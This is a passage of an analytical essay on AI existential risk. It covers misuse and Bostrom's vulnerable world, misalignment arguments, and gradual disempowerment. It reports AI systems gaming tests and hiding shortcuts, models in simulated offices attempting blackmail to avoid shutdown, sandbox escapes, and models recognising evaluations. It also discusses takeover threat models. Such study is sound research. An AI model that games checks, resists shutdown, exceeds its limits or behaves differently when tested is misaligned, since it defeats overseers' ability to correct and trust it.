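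The hypothesis says that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

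- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve shared problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

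He describes four types of vulnerability, and only Type 1 is mainly about misuse in the usual sense.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people use it by mistake | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |
| **1** | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it | Easy nuclear weapons |
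| **2a** | Powerful actors gain from causing mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first |
| **2b** | Very many people gain from small harms that add up to devastation | Much worse global warming |

Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that it is false.

### "If development continues"

In earlier work Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. In terms of the urn, people who keep drawing will eventually empty it, including any black ball it holds.

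The conjecture resembles the autonomy claim, but its proviso makes it weaker. It leaves open whether development will continue, when any capability will arrive, and which will arrive first. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. Even if people were bound to develop every possible technology, he points out, it would still help to have the protection before the weapon. His advice depends on the order being open, whereas the founders of Mechanize think it is largely fixed.

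The proviso makes little practical difference to his argument, though, because he thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up some lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. His case for extraordinary policing and global governance therefore rests partly on how much research he thinks people can hold back. Someone who thought governments could keep a dangerous field closed for centuries would see less need for either.

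### How much society contributes

Bostrom's hypothesis includes the three social features in its definition, so the same invention can be fatal in one world and survivable in another. It is therefore not a pure effects claim, though it may look like one because the black ball does its damage whoever draws it. The chance of a Type 1 disaster, for example, depends on how many people could cause one, what share of them would want to, and how many of those the police would miss.

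Suppose one person in a million would carry out an attack if able to, and the police stop nobody. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance of at least one attack is about 0.1 per cent. If a million have it, the chance is about 63 per cent, and with ten million an attack is almost certain. If the police stop 99 in every 100 attackers, the chance with ten million falls to about 10 per cent. The invention determines how many people have the ability, and AI that helped novices would increase that number. But people's motives and the quality of policing matter just as much.

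The arithmetic also explains why Bostrom expects little from improving people's motives. Halving the apocalyptic residual would halve the expected number of attackers, but he thinks it would reduce Type 1 risk by perhaps only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be, and having fewer attackers helps only if its destructiveness falls within a narrow range. Halving their number hardly helps if one attacker could kill everyone and thousands are willing, and it changes nothing if devastation needs far more attackers than exist.

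In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute objects to treating danger as an inherent property of an invention. He writes about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is such a recipe depends partly on its surroundings, since a germ that devastates one population may do nothing to another that is immune. It also depends on what people invented earlier. If inventions are balls drawn from an urn, as in Bostrom's image, and a ball's colour shows how harmful it is, then the colour could depend on which balls are already out. Long-range nuclear missiles, for example, would be less dangerous in a world that already had an effective shield against them.

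Nielsen makes an exception for what he calls dominant recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any environment. One example would be a cheap way to create a large black hole on the Earth's surface, although he considers it implausible. If such recipes exist, suppressing the research that leads to them may be the only protection, and the urn metaphor fits.

Bostrom had already begun to make part of Nielsen's correction. He says that vulnerabilities can open and close as protective technology develops, and he suggests picturing some of the balls in his urn of inventions as tied together with elastic bands, so that drawing one pulls out others. Nielsen also agrees with Bostrom about the danger. He expects people to discover recipes for ruin if existing institutions continue to guide research, and he thinks superintelligence would bring them sooner. He also argues that an AI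 that obeyed its owner perfectly could still be catastrophic, because the power it gives whoever controls it matters most.

Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". Narayanan and Kapoor say nearly the same about phishing and marketing, but they conclude that defences should go elsewhere, whereas von Neumann concluded that the danger is intrinsic to technological power. Both conclusions can be right, because people may be able to block a danger further along even if nobody can remove it from the tool.

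### Which policies follow

For anyone who thinks tools are neutral, the obvious policy is to punish people who misuse them. Punishment works best on people with something to lose, such as a swindler who wants to spend the money. It fails against the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, some of whom would accept certain capture. Open models also make misuse harder to punish, because their developers can't normally see who is using them.

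Restricting release makes sense only if a model adds to the danger and attackers have no equally good substitute. The main advantage of keeping a model closed is that its developer can watch how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and think it is much easier to judge an account after hundreds of queries than to have the model judge each query as it arrives. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using its model Claude for worrying biological research and blocked them. Gounder complains that the law did not require the company to do this. Nobody could have blocked the same conversations if the scientists had run the model on their own computers. But monitoring also gives a private company power to decide which research is acceptable, a power that defenders of open models want to spread more widely.

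Narayanan and Kapoor think the main policy should be to build defences where attacks arrive. They also want outside experts to test what attackers can do with the newest models, so that defenders get early warning. They admit that this approach burdens the rest of society, since anyone who looks at a realistic photograph must now wonder whether it is real. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden, although the law offers no way to make them. Bostrom also wants protective technology, but doubts that it will exist for every threat.

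The two sides mostly disagree because they have different harms in mind. A filter that stops 99 per cent of phishing emails is a success, because people can live with the rest. The same failure rate would be intolerable if each failure killed a million people. Bostrom says that the more damage a single incident does, the harder it can be to cause while the world still counts as vulnerable. Marginal-risk analysis suits frequent, limited harms, where evidence accumulates and people can learn from mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it can't deal with unknown threats, and they set aside AI takeover scenarios.

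Bostrom considers responding to the worst cases with surveillance on a scale that no society has attempted. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, whose cameras and microphones upload to a computer that alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At about $140 a person per year, he calculates, it would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, explaining that they are well known and that he doesn't mean to imply they are weak. They are certainly serious, since a government could use such a system to crush any opposition. The system also would not prevent a Type 2a disaster, in which governments themselves are the danger.

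A society could first monitor a few critical steps instead of everyone's daily life. Bostrom suggests vetting people who work in certain laboratories and letting only a few closely watched companies make DNA to order. This would protect against only some black balls. It would work whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook, so supporters of open models have a strong reason to want it.

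How much surveillance a society needs depends partly on how developers release their technology. If a dangerous capability exists only on a company's computers, the company can watch a limited number of accounts. Once anyone can run it at home, somebody has to watch the materials, the laboratories or the people. Developers can't take back published weights, but they can release a withheld model later, when better evidence or defences exist. Waiting is therefore most useful when the possible harm is extreme and the evidence is poor, and least useful when similar models are already in circulation.

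## Misalignment: whether AI stops being a tool

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. Unlike misuse, it could cause harm even if everyone meant well. The best-known argument that it will is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, describes their main prediction that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

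The prediction is conditional. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, quotes the book's thesis that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can still prevent this.

Their argument has four steps:

1. Training does not give developers precise control over an AI's goals.
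2. Most of the goals an AI might end up with would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
3. A superintelligence would be capable enough to succeed against human resistance.
4. The result therefore doesn't depend on who builds it or what they intend.

### What training controls

Developers train a modern model by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into its code. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this training can make an AI seem friendly in situations like those in its training, but they doubt that the friendliness would last once the AI had new technology and new options.

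*Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic found that the model occasionally cheated on programming tasks. Instead of writing a program that worked, it would return the answers a test expected or alter the test. Some users complained that it hid these shortcuts in other files. Neither Anthropic nor the users wanted this, but training had rewarded models that cheated without getting caught.

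This is good evidence that training can teach a model something its developers did not intend, but much weaker evidence that a model will acquire goals of its own. The shortcuts only served the task the model was given, and developers can change what training rewards.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum reply to the book, takes the danger seriously but rejects Yudkowsky's view that disaster is more than 98 per cent likely. Its account of the core argument begins with the claim that nobody can predict what AI systems will do once they are much more powerful and have far more options than in training. This unpredictability is a reason to worry, but it can't by itself justify near certainty of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares also need a reason to think that very different goals would all lead to disaster.

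### Instrumental convergence

Their reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended both this idea and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. On this view, greater intelligence makes an AI better at finding whatever its goal requires without making it kinder.

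*Instrumental Convergence*, another part of the book's supplement, compares this to driving. Drivers head to many different places, but nearly all drivers have to stop for fuel. A superintelligence would likewise have reasons to stay in operation, acquire resources and prevent people from building a competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be indifferent to people rather than hostile, and think nearly any goal that gave no weight to human interests would turn out badly for humans.

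*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) formalizes part of this idea. In its model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximizes expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney treats its utilities as random, with no outcome favored over the others. An intermediate goal is convergent if most agents with random utilities would pursue it.

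Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent is equally likely to prefer any of them. One option lets it choose later between two of the outcomes, while the other leads straight to the third. The agent will take the flexible option two-thirds of the time. If the flexible option covers 99 outcomes out of 100, the agent will take it 99 per cent of the time. The agent doesn't need to value power for its own sake, because power is the ability to get whichever outcome it prefers.

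Most real choices are less simple. A fortune and the command of an army are both forms of power, but which is more useful depends on what a person wants to do. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's final goals often can't use convergence to predict its choice. He thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because their position is closer to the example with 99 outcomes. The argument is therefore strongest for a superintelligence that could take over the world, and much weaker for the systems companies sell today.

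Tarsney writes that an argument for catastrophe would also have to show that developers cannot tell, before deployment, whether they have trained the tendency out of a system. He is not sure how hard it will be for them to tell. Random utilities represent complete ignorance about a system's goals, but developers are not completely ignorant. They train models on human writing and on human judgements of the models' answers, which presumably makes some goals far more likely than others.

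*The Resource Frame*, an essay on AI and evolution, raises a different doubt. Survival and reproduction shaped every feature of living things, but no comparable process selects AI systems for self-preservation. A model may learn survival-oriented goals from its training data, but those goals would not shape everything else about it. This is a fair warning against assuming that machines share animal instincts, but it doesn't answer the argument from convergence, which requires only that a system have a goal it can't achieve if it is switched off. How much reason the system has to avoid being switched off depends on that goal. A system whose only goal is to finish a ten-minute task has little use for another year of operation.

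### Superior capability and the builder's intentions

The book's sixth chapter, on what would happen in a conflict, is titled "We'd Lose", according to *Resources for Chapter 6*. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* makes this claim true by definition, because it defines artificial superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A critic can still ask whether a system that far surpasses people in mathematics or programming would meet that definition. Destroying humanity would also take factories, energy and the cooperation or deception of many people, and skill in one field may not provide all of these.

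In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to people who want responsible developers to reach superintelligence first. They argue that today's AI engineers are worse off than the Chernobyl operators, who had a well-understood reactor and safety manuals, even though they ignored the manuals. Nobody has a comparable manual for AI. In their view, developers' good intentions would not help, because they would not know how to build those intentions into the AI.

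Whether it matters who wins the AI race depends on how much control developers have over their systems' goals. If training gave no useful control, it would make no difference whether a careful or a reckless company won. If it gives partial control, a company that spends longer on testing and correction could have a better chance than its rival of getting those goals right, though perhaps still not a good one.

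### What the book assumes about technology

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the neutrality claim, since they think good intentions would not help. An instrumentalist might call a system that doesn't follow its users' instructions a defective tool, but even ordinary defects conflict with neutrality. If a car's brakes fail, the harm comes from the manufacturer's work, not the driver's purposes. The neutrality claim can therefore be false of an AI system even if the system has nothing like a mind.

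MIRI's *The Problem* makes a strong effects claim and rejects the autonomy claim. The effects claim covers only systems built with something like current methods. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities* says that humanity should build superintelligence someday, after it has greatly improved its understanding. A substantivist who thought the technology itself was bound to displace human life could not say this. The view is closer to Winner's account of the tomato harvester, in which the harm follows from a particular way of making the machine.

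*Can a technology really be stopped?* disputes the autonomy claim, arguing that governments are good at slowing technology down, often too good. The United States strictly regulates medicines, housing and nuclear power, and every state requires hairdressers to take an examination. Yudkowsky and Soares would like much less of this regulation, but they take it as proof that people can hold back an industry when they decide to. In *Resources for Chapter 13* they call for a long worldwide ban on advanced AI development, and their supplement includes a draft treaty to enforce one.

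Licensing hairdressers is a poor precedent for restraining rival states, because deregulating hairdressing gives no country a military advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better answer to the argument from competition. If a superintelligence kills whoever builds it, it gives its builder no advantage, and one of the three conditions in Dafoe's theory fails. Governments that believed this would have no reason to race to build it.

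Governments would still have a reason to race to build systems just short of superintelligence. Such a system might be enormously useful to an army or a company, and nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Because of this uncertainty, the draft treaty forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence as well as the final step. Competition could therefore lead governments to build a dangerous system even if none of them wanted one.

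### Two meanings of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" causes confusion here because it can describe a machine or the course of technological change. An autonomous agent is a system that acts for a long time without a person directing each step. In his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology*, Winner used the term for the idea that technological development has escaped human control.

A thing can be autonomous in either sense without the other. A nuclear warhead does nothing by itself, but governments may feel unable to stop building them. A robot vacuum cleaner steers itself around a room, but nobody had to invent one. *Resources for Chapter 3* uses only the sense that concerns machines. It says an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers events towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not it has feelings. An AI could do this even if people had been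 free not to build it.

It is easy to slide from the claim that AI can act independently to the claim that its development can't be stopped. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes companies that want "AI employees" able to act independently, and continues, "If it can be done, it will be done". The companies' demand is some evidence for that prediction. The machines' independence is not, because a legislature can ban autonomous machines just as it can ban other machines.

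People also make the opposite mistake when they infer from engineers' choice to build a system that engineers will be able to control it. The choice shows that the system's arrival was not inevitable, but not how the system will behave afterwards.

The two senses are connected because an AI that could prevent people from shutting it down and went on to design its own successors would put technological development outside human control. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would happen soon after somebody built a superintelligence, so on their account the autonomy claim is false now but would suddenly become true. Hughes also thought that technologies become harder to redirect over time, but he attributed this to the investments and habits of the people around them.

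### Tool AI and agent AI

If the danger comes from agents, developers could try to build useful AI that is not an agent. *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022) discusses a debate about this between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo suggested that "tool AIs", which perform particular tasks, might be safer, and that an AI might reason about hypothetical plans without acquiring any drive to carry them out. Yudkowsky doubted this distinction because a system that finds excellent plans already has to search for actions that lead to a result, which is most of what an agent does.

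Companies have since put much of their effort into agents. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give two explanations. The first is that customers want agents and investors are excited about them. The second is that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so even a developer who wanted a docile tool might not get one.

If agents exist mainly because they sell, a law or a change in demand could bring tools back. If training for difficult work produces agents anyway, a government that wanted only tools would have to limit how capable they became. Tarsney leans towards the view that developers choose to make agents, pointing out that language models are not very agentic by themselves and that developers turn them into agents by embedding them in larger systems, which take an objective from a user and carry out a plan. But this description fits the models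 of a few years ago, which developers trained mostly to predict text, better than the models they now train directly on long tasks.

### The instrumentalist reply

Some critics think the discussion starts from a false picture of AI. Milton Mueller, a scholar of Internet governance at Georgia Tech, objects to treating AGI as an autonomous actor. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Mueller, 2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". If there is no such actor, policy should address the people and companies that build AI systems, connect them to other things and use them.

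*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on a computer science blog, makes a related objection to the book. It accepts that a crafty, sentient AI determined to destroy humanity could succeed, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

Such objections don't answer the book's argument, though they work well against anyone who imagines a resentful machine. The argument relies on how AI systems behave and leaves open whether they have feelings or desires like a person's. A critic would have to show that AI systems will not reliably pursue unintended outcomes, or that people will be able to correct them when they do. Mueller's concern about governance is separate and can be valid even if the book is right. A court can hold a company responsible for a system the company couldn't control, much as it can hold a factory owner responsible for an explosion.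 The system's unpredictability may even be a reason for a stricter standard.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs two more arguments that the danger comes from people. It takes both from newspapers, blogs and interviews and restates them as numbered premises.

According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, ignorance or malice, so reducing those failings would reduce the danger. On this view, societies already have other reasons to reduce them, so they have little need to spend much on studying AI takeover.

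Swoboda and colleagues doubt the opening claim. Several groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combined their results. A defender could call that a failing too, perhaps a lack of coordination. But if every harmful decision counts as frailty, so does the cause of every technological accident, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do. They also reply that people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter, and that some failings may be impossible to fix in time. For example, leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong.

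The frailty argument is also less instrumentalist than it looks, because it covers mistakes in design, including a failure to give a system the right values, as well as mistakes in use. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept its opening claim, since they think building a superintelligence with present methods would be a catastrophic human error. They would reject only the conclusion that nobody needs to study what happens next.

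According to the checkpoints argument, people will have several opportunities to intervene before an AI could destroy them. They can decide whether to build a superintelligence, automate the whole economy or give an AI access to weapons, and they can switch off an AI that becomes threatening. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, because it would depend on people for energy and chips as people depend on plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that if an AI tried to exterminate people, they would notice and turn off the computers. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

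Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoints that come after superintelligence arrives unconvincing. A system that far exceeded people in planning, persuasion and computer security could earn money, gain access without permission and prepare for attempts to shut it down. This is right about a system that fits the definition of superintelligence, but the conclusion depends mostly on that definition. An AI could be superhuman at programming and still be poor at running a power station. People might have a good chance of stopping such a system, and it would probably come before one that was better at everything.

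The checkpoint before superintelligence seems more promising to them, provided that developers can recognise the danger and cooperate. They doubt that developers can do either, because AI systems have gained abilities that nobody predicted, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed in 2023.

Steven Pinker gives the shortest version of the argument. His advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one." He meant this as reassurance, but Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the same thing. They disagree with him about whether people will follow the advice unless governments compel them to.

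### Behaviour that differs between models

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that people will lose control of superintelligence by default, meaning that the usual methods and amount of care won't prevent it. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers can check whether existing models, which developers build with broadly similar methods, tend to go beyond their instructions.

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, reports that Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies in simulated offices. Each model worked as an email agent with a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing, and then faced a situation in which it could achieve the goal or avoid shutdown only through misconduct. Essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail, espionage or worse. So many developers are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so something common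 to their methods or training data probably contributed. However, the researchers built the scenarios to force a choice, and the results don't show how often models would do such things in ordinary work.

Later results vary much more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a test in which the earlier Mythos 5 acted outside the limits set for it in 39 per cent of scenarios. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

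The difference counts against the idea that AI is a neutral tool. Nobody's intentions changed between one model and the next, so the difference must come mostly from the models. Whoever trains a model therefore helps decide how it will act, even when users give each model the same instructions.

It also counts against the idea that current methods determine the outcome, because one company, working within the same general approach, produced models that behaved very differently. The behaviour also did not simply get worse as the models became more capable. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new model is better at finding software flaws, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls it the most powerful model in the world.

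Even at a rate of 3.1 per cent, a model would have about a 79 per cent chance of breaking its limits at least once in 50 similar situations, assuming the risk was the same in each and independent of the others. Minor breaches may be tolerable because people can notice them and correct the model, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that would need to succeed only once.

They could also say that good behaviour in a test reveals little about a far more capable system with more options. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes their view hard to test. If cheating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts as evidence for them, then a large fall in cheating should count at least a little against them. They can justify giving the fall less weight, because an AI only pretending to be safe would also behave well when it thought someone was watching.

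That possibility matters more when a model can recognise a test. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

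Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model would pass a test 97 per cent of the time. If an unsafe model would pass only 30 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50 to 76 per cent. If an unsafe model would recognise the test and pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 52 per cent.

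A model can recognise a test without deceiving the people who run it, and it may behave the same way whether or not it suspects one. Researchers can look for a difference by comparing cases in which the model's output mentions a possible test with cases in which it doesn't, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. If they found a difference, the low rates would be a poor guide to behaviour in real use. That would weaken the argument that the outcome isn't fixed, but strengthen the argument that AI isn't a neutral tool, because the same instructions would produce different behaviour depending on whether the model recognised the test.

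## The argument that humans lose influence gradually

AI could also do harm without misuse or misalignment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that analysts who sort AI's dangers into misuse and accidents look only at the last step before the harm, and so miss structural risk. This is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives and institutions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. Armies depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to start and spread a war that governments entered largely for defensive reasons. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as intended and nobody had misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it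 may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

Existing incentives can also make a technology more dangerous. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, though commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that it would be oversensitive and make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More careful engineers might have left the brake on, but they would have faced the same pressure.

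The crash was also an accident, so the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, warns that defining structural risk as any risk with especially important structural causes would make its boundaries vague.

Neither instrumentalism nor determinism explains both examples well. An instrumentalist can't blame the railways' users, since none of them used the trains for a bad purpose. A determinist who looked only at the car's technology would miss the career and market pressures that made it unsafe. In such cases, changing one person's behaviour barely changes the risk, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe favour rules that change everyone's behaviour at once, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

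### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned this way of thinking into an argument about existential catastrophe. They think people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in what AI can do, even if each system does exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and boycott. They think it matters more, though it is less visible, that economies, states and cultures have always needed people to run them. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they are paid, and the customer can afford it because she is paid for her work too. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of this work, workers would lose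 most of this income, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect employers who would prefer to keep their staff to lose business to companies that hand more decisions to AI. Their argument therefore relies on selection by competition, and they cite Dafoe's 2015 article on it. They also expect people to stop training for work that AI may soon do, which would speed up the replacement. This has not yet happened in Britain. King's College London's *Students not yet dissuaded by AI exposure in choice of degree subject* reports that applications for heavily exposed subjects have risen even as entry-level openings in those fields begin to decline.

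Culture has depended on people to spread its ideas and customs, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make another company's model behave like Sydney. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because people did most of the spreading.

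Kulveit and colleagues argue that states' need for taxpayers, officials and soldiers encouraged governments to educate people and extend their rights. Like *Water Above the Ocean*, they cite states that depend on revenue from natural resources as a warning. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, which limits what a government that relies on them can demand. Automated forces would remove that limit. The warning about resource-rich states has exceptions, such as Norway, which earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that existing institutions matter as well as the source of revenue.

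An obvious reply is that these systems would keep one another in check. For example, voters could make the state tax AI companies and use the money to support people who lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence between systems can just as easily work against people, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape policy and public attitudes. This support could also leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them.

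In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people no longer steer the economy, but it grows and they live well on investments or a basic income. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Owning shares might not prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay in which Millidge observes that England's landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

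### Kasirzadeh's accumulation of damage

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes a slow route to catastrophe, but one in which institutions break down. On this accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it might once have survived. The paper contrasts this with the "decisive" route, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster.

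She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and household devices are easy to hack. Governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't cooperate because nobody trusts anybody. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

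Several of these harms are ordinary misuse, so the story is only partly about structural risk. The remedies also differ. Kasirzadeh wants a network of regulators to watch each sector and share warnings, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread between banks. Such a network might miss the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which crime falls, tax revenue rises and every service works. To detect that future, they propose measuring indicators such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

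### Jedlička's critique

In August 2026 the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticised both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* He welcomes their attention to politics and culture but thinks they remain determinist. In his reading, every feedback loop in them makes the danger worse, and people do nothing as society moves towards catastrophe.

He suggests several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is interpretation, because people respond to what they believe is happening. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. With AI, the true cause of a round of layoffs may matter less than what the public blames for it.

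Beliefs matter more once people organise around them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that these revolts often had little lasting effect, but thinks today's workers may do better because many are skilled professionals. Hollywood screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI, and won some. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to organise in its defence.

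Lock-in means that early decisions become hard to reverse. An 1846 act of Parliament settled a dispute between British railways over the width of their track. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped establish one of them as the standard. Decisions about whether to publish a model's weights, or what to train it to refuse, could last in the same way. Lock-in resembles Hughes's technological momentum. It shows that the future depends on particular decisions, but it is an odd item in a list of things that might resist disempowerment, because a society could lock in its dependence on AI as easily as its protections against it.

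Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different governments. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues ignore these differences when they describe disempowerment as "global and permanent". Their partial answer is that if some countries hold back, the strongest economies may be those whose citizens have the least power. Differences between countries protect people only if the countries that hold back can withstand pressure from the others, as Japan could before steamships arrived.

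His main proposal is that the expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology exists. He calls this a social singularity, by analogy with the technological singularity, and uses the term only for reactions strong enough to change how AI is developed, deployed or governed. For example, people who think superintelligence is near might force governments to stop it, which would make their prediction false.

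This is plausible, and it adds a cause missing from the two scenarios. But Jedlička accepts that upheaval might speed AI up, slow it down or prevent it, and that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order for decades. He also says his framework is not a complete predictive model. He gives good reasons to expect a more turbulent future than a smooth decline, but his case that it would be a better one is much weaker.

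### What the two papers say about resistance

Not all the feedback in these papers worsens the danger. Kasirzadeh draws the growth of harm as a zigzag to represent local recoveries, and she acknowledges that researchers don't know how to recognise the point at which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. Her story also includes political conflict. Companies fight the taxes for basic income and win, and when citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it.

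Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to possible remedies, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work, and better democratic procedures. They note that a stigma against an industry can severely damage its ability to recruit. In their conclusion, they write that people can still intervene.

A narrower charge of determinism still holds. Both papers mention resistance but rarely describe it succeeding. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason companies have to get around it. This is a determinist claim about competition, and it would not hold if a rule bound all the competitors. They accept that international coordination could make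 limits more effective, so the disagreement is over how likely such coordination is.

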